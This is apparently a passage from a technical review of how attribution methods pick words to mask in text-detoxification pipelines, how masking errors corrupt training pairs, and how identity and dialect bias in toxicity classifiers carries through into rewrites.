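Because set phrases are easy to guess, a mask built this way tends to miss stock insults and cover more unusual words instead. Even if the mask includes "waste", an infilling model given only "You are a ___ of space" is likely to put it back.

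Input marginalization's more natural sentences brought no clear benefit. Pham and colleagues removed the top-scoring 10% of words from the movie-review data and retrained the classifier, reasoning that losing the most important words should hurt accuracy most. Accuracy fell to 74.6% with plain deletion scores and to 76.2% with input marginalization, so the words that deletion ranked highest were slightly more important. When they removed 20% or 30% of words, the two methods did not differ significantly. The original evidence for input marginalization came from a test that also replaced words with BERT's guesses. When Pham and colleagues used a test that deletes words, plain deletion scored better, so each method did better on the test that resembled it.

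BERT's guesses did improve LIME, a method that repeatedly removes about half the words at random and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. When the classifier was retrained without the top 30% of words, its accuracy was 70.8% with BERT's replacements and 77.5% without them (lower is better). With half the sentence missing, BERT can no longer simply restore each word from its neighbours.

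Shapley values can have the opposite problem, giving credit to a word the classifier ignores. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways of treating absent features: replacing them with reference values, or averaging over their likely values given the features that are present. The two agree only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence are not. Suppose a classifier responds to "idiot" and ignores "complete", in a corpus where "complete" appears only before "idiot". With the averaging version, "complete" alone is enough to predict the insult, so adding it first raises the expected toxicity from 0.05 to 0.95. Each word gets a score of 0.45, and the mask covers "complete" as well as the insult.

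### Preferences for certain positions and word types

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested attribution methods on 20-token sequences that they had labelled at random, so no token carried information about the label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another used only full stops and commas, and a third shuffled distinct punctuation marks. They trained BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences from each dataset, using ten random seeds, and the classifiers performed at chance. They then applied six attribution methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients, both of these multiplied by the input, LIME and a version of SHAP) and recorded the top-scoring token in each of 1,000 test sequences.

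Neither position nor token type could predict the label, so the top tokens should have been spread evenly. The table shows how uneven the spread was, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. Each cell gives BERT first and ModernBERT second.

| Dataset | Position: plain gradients | Position: integrated gradients | Position: mean of six methods | Token type: mean of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.15 |
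| Full stops and commas | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Distinct punctuation marks | 0.44 / 0.05 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.29 |

Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in most cases. On the full stops and commas, ModernBERT's plain gradients were concentrated at the start of the sequence, while its integrated gradients were more evenly spread but higher on full stops than on commas. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but more token-type bias in 15 of 18.

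It is less clear how much of this bias comes from the attribution methods. A classifier that performs at chance still gives slightly different outputs for different sequences, and those differences could depend mainly on the first token. A faithful method would then favour the first token too. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure combines the classifier's bias with the method's. But the methods differed widely on the same classifiers (0.66 for plain gradients against 0.16 for integrated gradients, for example), so the classifier cannot be the whole explanation. For position, the method that differed most from the other five was also the most biased in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two standard faithfulness tests, did not reveal the bias, because their scores were near zero for plain gradients and most of the other methods.

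A second experiment used a real task, detecting statements about cause and effect, because a rewriting pipeline needs a classifier that performs better than chance. Each text contained three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. The experiment used all six orders of the sentences, so the one with the strongest signal came first, second and last equally often. Both classifiers had F1 scores above 0.98, where F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

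BERT's top scores still fell more often on the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal statement. ModernBERT's bias was only 0.01 to 0.03 on those texts, and on causal texts it ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with the version of SHAP. These figures are much smaller than most of the random-label figures, though they cover three sentence positions instead of 20 token positions. The methods also put more of their top scores on punctuation and function words such as "the" in texts with no causal statement.

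The same thing happens when a toxicity pipeline processes a polite sentence. The sentence contains no insult, but some token still ranks first. If the pipeline masks a fixed share of each text, or uses a relative threshold as MaRCo does, it will mask commas, articles or whatever is in the position the method tends to score highest. Because this bias is systematic, similar masking recurs across many texts, which matters once another model trains on them.

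### The dispute over attention weights

The dispute over using attention weights as importance scores began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace published two kinds of evidence against them.

First they compared attention weights with gradients and deletion scores in recurrent classifiers, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree fully and 0 if they are unrelated. On movie-review sentences, attention correlated with gradients at about 0.39 and with deletion scores at about 0.34. On newsgroup posts, both correlations were around 0.1. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to 0.69 on the movie reviews and about 0.65 on the newsgroup posts.

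In their other experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of a trained network and left everything else alone. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found another set that highlighted "was" and produced almost the same output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

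In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero to see whether the network's label changed. In networks whose last attention layer weights whole sentences, they compared zeroing the highest-weighted sentence with zeroing a random one. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither changed the label. When only one did, it was usually zeroing the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights carry some information. They attribute the unchanged labels partly to redundancy, since a question about sport may reveal its topic in several sentences.

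They then removed items in order of attention until the label changed, and did the same in order of gradient. In every network that mixes information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the label after fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. The mixing explains the difference, because by the time the network calculates its attention weights, the vector at the position of "the" may carry much of the information about a neighbouring "idiot". A high weight there applies to the mixed vector, but masking that position removes the word "the" rather than "idiot".

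In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing and objected only to the altered weights. A trained network calculates its attention weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one, so finding an alternative does not make the original false.

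Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to match the original predictions while using different attention, and partly succeeded. On film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of about 0.693. But attention trained to differ was much less useful when they transferred it to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On the film reviews, the simple network scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to differ.

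This shows that attention weights identify words that help to predict the label, but not that the original classifier relied on those words. A mask has to target the words the classifier did rely on, so the relevant question is whether removing the top-weighted word from the text changes the output. The argument over whether attention is the only possible explanation matters little here. The evidence on removal comes from Serrano and Smith's experiments and from the correlations with deletion scores, which Wiegreffe and Pinter do not dispute.

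That evidence has weaknesses too. Jain and Wallace defend gradients and deletion scores as standards of comparison partly because the two agree with each other more than either agrees with attention. But redundancy can push both scores to zero, as in min(1, x₁ + x₂), so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that either is right. All three papers also studied fairly simple networks, most of them recurrent, while current toxicity classifiers are usually transformers with many layers and attention heads. Every transformer layer mixes the words again, so the mismatch between positions and words is probably no smaller there.

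Raw attention weights also ignore the size of the vectors they multiply, a defect that *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions when listing proposed repairs. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. The paper also cites other researchers who asked why the field worries about the faithfulness of attention when methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist. In a pipeline, the main reason to use attention is that it takes less computation. The choice of method may also matter less if the system checks its edits as it goes, which could be why CF-Detox did about as well with attention weights as with KernelSHAP.

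### What complete scores cannot tell apart

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both gave credit to the two interchangeable insults because both methods are complete, meaning their scores must add up to the whole change in output. They are also linear, in the sense that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with both properties can be useless for some purposes.

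Their theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores for an input and has to decide between two descriptions of the model, A and B. A might be that the output rises when one feature increases slightly, and B that it falls. Specificity is the probability of correctly choosing A when A is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing B when B is true, each taken for the least favourable model that fits the description. For any complete and linear method and any way of reading the scores,

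specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

An attribution score depends on the whole distance from the baseline to the input, so it can mislead when the question is only about what happens near the input. Consider a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and three possible functions with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The first is a straight line. The second climbs to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays flat. The third climbs to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1 for all three, but increasing x slightly from 1 raises the output of the first function, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third.

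The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline extends beyond that neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also works for discrete features with more than a few values. The class of possible models must also include functions made of several straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The result does not apply to linear models, because they behave the same way everywhere. Nor does it apply to plain gradients when the changes are sufficiently small, because gradients describe such changes by definition.

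The guarantee fails only in the worst case, so real networks could behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

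Masking a word also differs from the situation in the theorem. A token is either present or absent, which is only two values, and removing it is a large change. The theorem therefore does not directly rule out using Shapley values to choose masks, but a similar ambiguity remains. Compare the classifier for which either insult is enough with one that needs both:

| Insults present | Toxicity if either is enough | Toxicity if both are needed |
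|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value of each insult | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Deletion score of each insult | 0.01 | 0.89 |

In the right-hand column, the first insult adds 0.01 and the second adds 0.89, so the average is again 0.45. Masking one insult removes almost all of the increase for this classifier and almost none for the other, but the Shapley values are the same for both. Deletion scores distinguish the two cases, although they miss both insults when either one is enough to raise the score.

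Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it. In one of their examples, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to find out, with 90% sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features. In a rewriting pipeline, one run is enough to settle the narrower question of whether a particular mask and replacement lower the classifier's toxicity estimate. Finding the smallest mask that works is harder, because the number of possible masks doubles with every extra token. Attribution scores can still help in choosing which masks to try first.

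## How a wrong mask becomes a wrong training example

A mask can spoil a training pair in two ways. If it misses a toxic word, the target (the rewrite that the second model learns to produce) is still toxic, although the pipeline labels it clean. If it covers a harmless word, infilling may change the content, and the second model learns to make similar changes. The mask for "Only an idiot would close the window on Sundays" makes both errors.

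### The two errors in numbers

A hypothetical pipeline processes 10,000 sentences, each with 20 tokens, 2 of which are toxic. It masks the 4 highest-scoring tokens in each sentence. Each toxic token independently has a 0.8 probability of being masked, and infilling replaces every masked token with a harmless new word.

On average, the mask covers 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 toxic tokens, so the other 2.4 masked tokens come from the 18 harmless ones. It covers both toxic tokens with probability 0.8² = 0.64. The other 36% of sentences keep at least one toxic token, which leaves 3,600 toxic targets.

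Most of the harmless tokens are masked because the mask is too large. It covers four tokens per sentence, but only two are toxic, so even perfect scores would mask 2 harmless tokens. Scoring errors add another 0.4 per sentence.

The real loss may be smaller, because infilling can restore the original word, as MaRCo's is designed to do. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) mask and infill parts of written explanations in *RORA* and observe that infilling tends to restore words masked by accident. This holds only for words that don't correlate strongly with the label. Infilling is therefore less likely to restore a harmless word that occurs mostly in toxic comments.

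The pipeline can also run a toxicity filter over the finished pairs and discard those with toxic targets. Suppose the filter never discards a clean target. An independent filter might catch 90% of the toxic ones, while a filter with the same blind spots as the source classifier might catch only 30%:

| | No filter | Independent filter | Filter with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean targets | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
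| Toxic targets | 3,600 | 360 | 2,520 |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 6,760 | 8,920 |
| Share of targets that are toxic | 36% | 5.3% | 28% |

Neither filter repairs the other kind of error. Each of the 6,400 clean targets has still had 2 harmless tokens masked.

### Which errors a trained model learns

The damage depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Suppose the second model is a toxicity classifier trained on the originals, labelled toxic, and the rewrites, labelled clean. If the mask misses 20% of toxic words at random, then for every 100 toxic texts containing "idiot" there are 20 rewrites labelled clean that still contain it. Of the texts containing the word, 83% are still labelled toxic, so the classifier can learn that it is an insult.

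Now suppose the mask always misses certain insults, including "bonehead", and always catches the rest. The overall miss rate can still be 20%, but "bonehead" appears in 100 toxic texts and 100 supposedly clean ones. The classifier cannot learn from these data that the word is an insult.

Research on label noise supports the distinction. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that with enough data, certain networks can approach the best possible classifier as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. The proof requires errors to be spread evenly over the wrong classes, so below the limit the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one.

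In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) came close to this limit in practice. Their networks recognised handwritten digits with more than 90% accuracy after training on 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, about 89% of all labels were wrong. Training with this much noise required a larger dataset. The networks also tolerated wrong labels that favoured easily confused classes, so consistent errors do not always ruin training.

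Systematic label errors reduce accuracy more than random ones. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model to sort messages into named options, using 2,818 examples written by a language model. With clean labels, it was 86.9% accurate. Making 10% of the labels wrong at random had no detectable effect, and making 20% wrong lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. When the 20% of wrong labels always went to the option most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Khan and Misri estimate that the full dataset was then as useful as about 455 clean examples, compared with about 1,100 under random errors. Each noisy result comes from a single run. They also chose the confusable options with the help of the test questions, which may exaggerate the gap.

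*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) tests conditions closer to those in a masking pipeline. It reports that accuracy fell by only about 10% when 70% of labels were wrong at random, but by up to 35% on a Hausa dataset where weak supervision got 50% of the labels wrong. Weak supervision means labelling texts with automatic methods such as rules, which make the same mistake whenever the same words come up. The datasets differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Methods for handling noisy labels improved accuracy by less than 1.5% under weak supervision. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) also cites evidence that such methods do not improve BERT's best performance when the errors depend on the text.

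*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) provides the fairest comparison, using small models that learned addition partly from their own answers. The models coped with random answers to up to 80% of the 19-digit problems, though their training data also included correct answers to shorter problems. With the same amount of data and training, a model's own answers did more harm than randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy. A model's own mistakes follow patterns (most of the wrong digits were off by one), and another round of training can reinforce those patterns.

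A rewriter produces words instead of choosing among a few labels, and at most positions the right word is the one in the input. This limits the damage when the mask covers harmless words at random. In the invented case, the mask covers each harmless token 13% of the time, so the token stays unchanged in at least 87% of pairs, and copying it remains the most likely output.

That protection is lost when an attribution method consistently favors certain positions, and some methods tend to score the first word highest. In the invented case, 10,000 of the 24,000 masked harmless tokens could be the first words of the sentences, with the other 14,000 spread over the remaining positions. The first word would then be masked and replaced in every training pair, and the rewriter would learn to change it. The other harmless words would still be unchanged in about 92% of pairs.

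Copying does harm when the mask misses a toxic word. The insult "idiot" stays in 20% of pairs. In the other 80%, infilling replaces it with a variety of words, and if ten replacements are equally common, each appears in 8% of pairs. The insult is then the most likely single output, so a rewriter that always produces the most likely word would keep it every time, even though most of its training pairs remove it. Random misses therefore need not average out in a rewriter, because the correct outputs are split among many words, each of which can be rarer than the one wrong output.

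Researchers have studied the same effect in machine translation. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that if 1% of training translations repeat the source sentence, and each sentence has more than 100 equally likely correct translations, repeating the source becomes the most likely output. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that 1.1% to 2.0% of the training examples in two standard datasets were such copies.

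Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, added faulty sentence pairs to a German–English training corpus and measured the effect with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. Adding 5% mismatched pairs, made by shuffling sentences, lowered the score from 27.2 to 26.5. Adding instead 5% of pairs in which the translation was a copy of the German sentence lowered it to 17.6. When they added 20% of such copies, so that one pair in six was a copy, 60% of the system's outputs repeated the source exactly.

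Those figures do not apply directly to detoxification, where a good rewrite should copy most of the original. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* counts a target as a copy if it and its source share at least half of their combined vocabulary. If four words in a sentence of 20 distinct words are correctly replaced with new ones, the two versions share 16 of 24 distinct words, so the rewrite would count as a copy. The narrower danger in detoxification is that the rewriter may copy the few words it should remove.

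### Editing until the label flips

A four-token mask misses a toxic word that ranks fifth by attribution score. CF-Detox can still reach the word because it keeps editing until the source classifier's label flips, but the extra edits have a drawback.

Suppose a 20-token sentence contains two toxic tokens, and its label flips only when both are gone. With a perfect ranking, the search makes two edits. With a random ranking, the later of the two toxic tokens is on average at position 2 × 21/3 = 14, so the search also changes an average of 12 harmless tokens. Both searches end with a sentence free of toxic words, so the toxicity of the final text is a poor measure of the quality of the scores, and the number of edits is a much better one.

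Bhan and colleagues treat sparsity, the share of the text left unchanged, as a sign of faithfulness, and they rank integrated gradients first, though its lead is small. On DynaHate, the BERT version had a sparsity of 87.4% with integrated gradients, 86.8% with attention weights and 86.1% with KernelSHAP. A short edit can also exploit a weakness in the classifier, so high sparsity doesn't prove that the edit removed the toxic content.

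The stopping rule accepts any edit that flips the classifier's label, whether or not the insult is gone. Bhan and colleagues note that their method is therefore formally close to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a classifier.

Small changes to a text can fool a toxicity classifier. Gusev (2022), in *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing*, tested a public Russian classifier with changes that should not affect its label. Typos in toxic words caused errors in 24.2% of tests, and converting sentences to lower case did so in 73.9%. Gusev's own classifier, trained on data that included such altered texts, had error rates of 2.8% and 34.8%.

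Searching makes the problem worse because every candidate is another chance for the classifier to pass a toxic rewrite. If each rewrite that keeps the insult has an independent 1% chance of passing as non-toxic, the probability that at least one of 100 such rewrites passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. Gusev saw something similar when he used automatic metrics to choose among several candidate rewrites. The metrics improved but the human ratings did not, because the system was finding texts that were "wrong for humans but good for automatic metrics".

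In Bhan and colleagues' experiments, a separate classifier still rated 17% of the BERT version's DynaHate rewrites toxic. Some of those ratings may be wrong, but a pipeline that used the flipped label as proof of detoxification would add all of these rewrites to the training data as clean text.

A stricter threshold, such as the 0.25 in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, helps with borderline cases but not when the classifier is confidently wrong.

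### What a mask leaves behind

Masking a word leaves the surrounding grammar intact. Jiang and colleagues encountered this problem while developing a way to evaluate written explanations of answers. Because some explanations merely restate the answer, the researchers used integrated gradients on a small model to find the words that revealed it. They considered masking those words and testing whether the rest of the explanation was still informative.

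In pilot experiments, however, models could infer a masked negation from the surrounding grammar. In "She did ___ eat meat", for instance, the verb form suggests that the hidden word is "not", since the positive sentence would normally be "She ate meat". Jiang and colleagues give no figures for the pilot, so it is unclear how often this happened.

The positions of the masks can also leak the answer. If the attribution method scores "yes" and "no" explanations differently, the masks fall in different places, and a model can learn to predict the answer from those positions. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues average each word's score over the whole dataset.

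These traces give a rewriter no new information, because it also receives the original sentence. They matter when the second model learns to tell toxic texts from clean ones. In the corpus of *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, only the masked half of each pair contains mask symbols. The directions that the method extracts may therefore partly represent the mask symbol instead of toxicity. Masking the same number of harmless words in the toxic halves would remove this difference.

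Infilling removes the mask symbol but can leave traces of the original text. In "Only an ___ would close the library on Sundays", the article "an" requires a word that begins with a vowel sound, so "accountant" fits and "manager" doesn't. The scornful "Only an..." also stays. A classifier trained on many such rewrites as clean examples could learn to treat this phrasing as harmless.

Training on both masked and unmasked copies of each text is also not enough, as Jiang and colleagues show with a small constructed example. A model can use the revealing word when it is visible and rely on the rest of the text when that word is masked. This is the best strategy for both copies, so the training doesn't discourage the model from relying on the revealing word. Jiang and colleagues instead infill the revealing words once for each possible answer, so that the words are no longer associated with a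 particular answer.

### Filters and their blind spots

LEWIS, a style-transfer method from 2021 that Gusev describes, masks words chosen by their attention weights, fills the gaps with two language models, and keeps only the pairs on which a style classifier agrees with those models. The remaining pairs train a tagger and a generator. The tagger marks each word as "keep", "replace" or "delete" and marks where to insert new words, and the generator writes the new words. If infilling has changed a harmless word and the pair passes the filter, the tagger learns to mark that word for replacement.

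Classifier filters work best on errors that the classifier does not share. In the invented case, the filter with shared blind spots catches 30% of the 3,600 toxic targets. That figure would result if, for example, the filter caught 90% of 1,200 random misses and none of 2,400 errors from shared blind spots. Of the 2,520 toxic targets left, 120 would be random misses and 2,400 would come from shared blind spots, whose share would rise from two-thirds before filtering to 95% after. The remaining errors would be mostly consistent ones, which a trained model learns most easily.

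The filters also affect a rewriter's most likely output differently. If both filters catch targets with one toxic word as readily as those with two, the independent filter reduces the share of toxic tokens that survive from 20% to 3%, well below the share of each of the ten replacements. Copying the insult would then no longer be the most likely output. With the other filter, 16% survive, and copying the insult is still the most likely output.

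No source here measures how often a toxicity filter shares the source classifier's blind spots, so the 30% is only an assumption. Studies of language models that judge text suggest that overlap is common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked five models which of two responses was better, prompting each in two different ways to make ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was ρ = 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

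n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The more accurate judges were no more independent than the less accurate ones. Three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

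Mixing different kinds of models may help. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the error correlation was about 0.42 between leading models from different companies but only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open one. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge made errors in the same places.

Checking whether models agree does not catch the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that consistently shared errors leave no contradiction to detect. The check does work when models make different errors. In *Self-Improving Transformers*, five models trained from different random starting points multiplied numbers, and the pipeline kept an answer only if at least four of them gave it. Combined with a filter for answers that were too short, this led to nearly perfect multiplication of numbers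 of up to nine digits.

Toxicity classifiers have another weakness as filters. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) warns that services such as Perspective API were trained on forum comments written by people and were not intended to rate text written by a language model. Infilled sentences are partly written by a language model, so the warning applies to them.

Other filters compare the rewrite with the original. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, cleaned a set of detoxification pairs, most of them produced by machine translation or a language model, and reduced it from 21,659 pairs to 17,795. Among other checks, they discarded identical pairs and those whose overlap in five-character sequences was 0.90 or higher. This removes rewrites that changed almost nothing, but it does not test whether the right word changed. The library sentence has an overlap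 of 0.63 with the good rewrite ("accountant" for "idiot") and 0.61 with the bad one ("window" for "library"), so both would pass. The check can also discard good rewrites, because replacing one five-letter insult with another five-letter word in a text of 175 characters or more leaves the overlap at about 0.90 or above.

*SynthDetoxM* (2025) filters its synthetic pairs on both toxicity and similarity of meaning. Together these filters cover both kinds of error, but the similarity threshold has to be loose enough to accept the correct edit, so a wrong edit of the same size may also pass.

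Filtering also changes which texts remain. If a pipeline discards every sentence in which its scores missed the insult, the second model sees few examples of the insults that are hardest to detect. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, studied the effect of a narrow vocabulary by having language models write the toxic halves of training pairs. The human-written data contained 390 different insults, and a rewriter trained on them left 34 different insults in its test outputs. The synthetic datasets contained 293 to 386, and the rewriters trained on them left 36 to 49. Pletenev and colleagues blame the repetitive vocabulary, but the counts support this only weakly, since the dataset with the fewest insults led to 37 in the outputs, fewer than most of the others.

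Correcting bad examples avoids this loss. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a leading language model relabelled a standard corpus that marks which meaning each word has. Three existing systems improved by several percentage points when retrained with only the labels changed. A detoxification pipeline could similarly have another model rewrite the failed sentences, though that model's systematic errors would then enter the data.

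### Undoing needless edits

CF-Detox's refinement step tries to restore harmless words that the search changed. It applies integrated gradients again, but with the original text as the baseline instead of a neutral one, so the scores divide the change in the classifier's output among the replacements. If a rewrite changed both "idiot" and "library" and the toxicity fell from 0.91 to 0.08, replacing "idiot" might account for 0.80 of the drop and replacing "library" for 0.03. CF-Detox then repeats the search, trying the replacements with the largest shares of the drop first. Changing "idiot" flips the label, so the search stops and "library" stays in the text.

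Bhan and colleagues applied this step only to rewrites with at least two changed tokens. Sparsity improved by 4.7% with BERT and 4.8% with DistilBERT on DynaHate, and by 0.9% to 2.2% on the other two datasets. Even the largest average gain is less than one word in a 20-word text. For DistilBERT, the benefit grew with the number of changed tokens, reaching 11%.

They report sparsity and similarity to the original for this step, but not toxicity. That omission matters because refinement relies on the same classifier as the search. If the classifier responds to "only" and ignores "idiot", the search might first produce "Surely an accountant would close the library on Sundays". Because changing "only" was enough to flip the label, refinement would then put "idiot" back.

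## When the scores are right and the classifier is wrong

The classifier that responds to "only" is invented. The documented faults in real classifiers mostly concern the names of minority groups and the dialects that some of their members speak, and faithful scores pass these faults on to the mask.

### Names of minority groups

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each labelled toxic or non-toxic by human raters. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

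0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

A classifier that treated the word alone as a sign of toxicity would have been right more than half the time on its own training data.

Given the sentence "I am a gay man", a pipeline with faithful scores would mask "gay", and infilling might produce "I am a young man". If the pipeline masked only words that scored above a fixed cutoff, an unfaithful method that gave high scores only to swear words would leave the sentence unchanged.

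Dixon and colleagues tried to repair the classifier by adding 4,620 non-toxic passages to its training data, taken from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. They then tested it on 77,000 template sentences, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", filled with different identity terms. For each term, they measured the gap between its false positive rate (the share of non-toxic sentences wrongly labelled toxic) and the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, so most of the bias remained. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead raised the sum to 77.72, so the choice of passages mattered.

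### Dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar problem with African American English. They trained one classifier on each of two collections of labelled tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in White-aligned English.

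The problem did not show up in overall accuracy. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because most of the African American English tweets were already labeled "offensive".

Some of those labels were doubtful. Sap and colleagues had new annotators rate 1,351 tweets from 0 (not offensive to anyone) to 1 (offensive to someone). Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when annotators saw no information about dialect and 0.44 when they knew the likely dialect. A classifier trained on the ratings made without dialect information would learn a harsher standard for the same tweets.

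Masking also handles dialect badly, because a dialect feature can be a missing word. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives the pair "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". If a classifier rates the second sentence as more toxic, the cause is the missing "is", but attribution methods can only score words that are present, such as "She" or "at". Infilling might then restore standard grammar, and the second model would learn to change people's dialect when it detoxifies their sentences.

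### What detoxified language models lost

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested for this bias in the language model GPT-2 after applying four detoxification methods. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal vectors as the model generates text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

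Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. Before any detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations also found that detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. Part of the damage may come from the training data, which consisted of news comments instead of tweets, but that alone would not explain why the gap grew with stronger detoxification.

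*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* filtered the training data instead, removing documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, if Perspective API scored them above 0.05. This left 22% of the documents. A model trained on the full collection predicted text about male and female actors equally well. A model trained on the filtered documents predicted both less well, and the decline was larger for text about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and predictions for it worsened the most.

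The same classifier, Perspective API, then misjudged the filtered model. Of the outputs it still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". It also rated at least one continuation toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters judged a sample of 100 continuations per dialect and saw no clear difference in toxicity.

Neither study used attribution scores. They show that a classifier's bias can reach a language model through filtering and steering, but not how much a mask would add.

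### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The bias persists in classifiers that researchers still use. Ghimire tested toxic-bert, the separate model used to evaluate CF-Detox's rewrites. On 10,000 tweets per dialect, its average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard American English. The two sets also differed in content, so the gap overstates the effect of dialect if the African American English tweets contained more real abuse. Changing a single word avoids this problem. "That Muslim guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.90, and the same sentence with "Christian" scored 0.68. An evaluation using toxic-bert would therefore count replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in that sentence as a reduction in toxicity.

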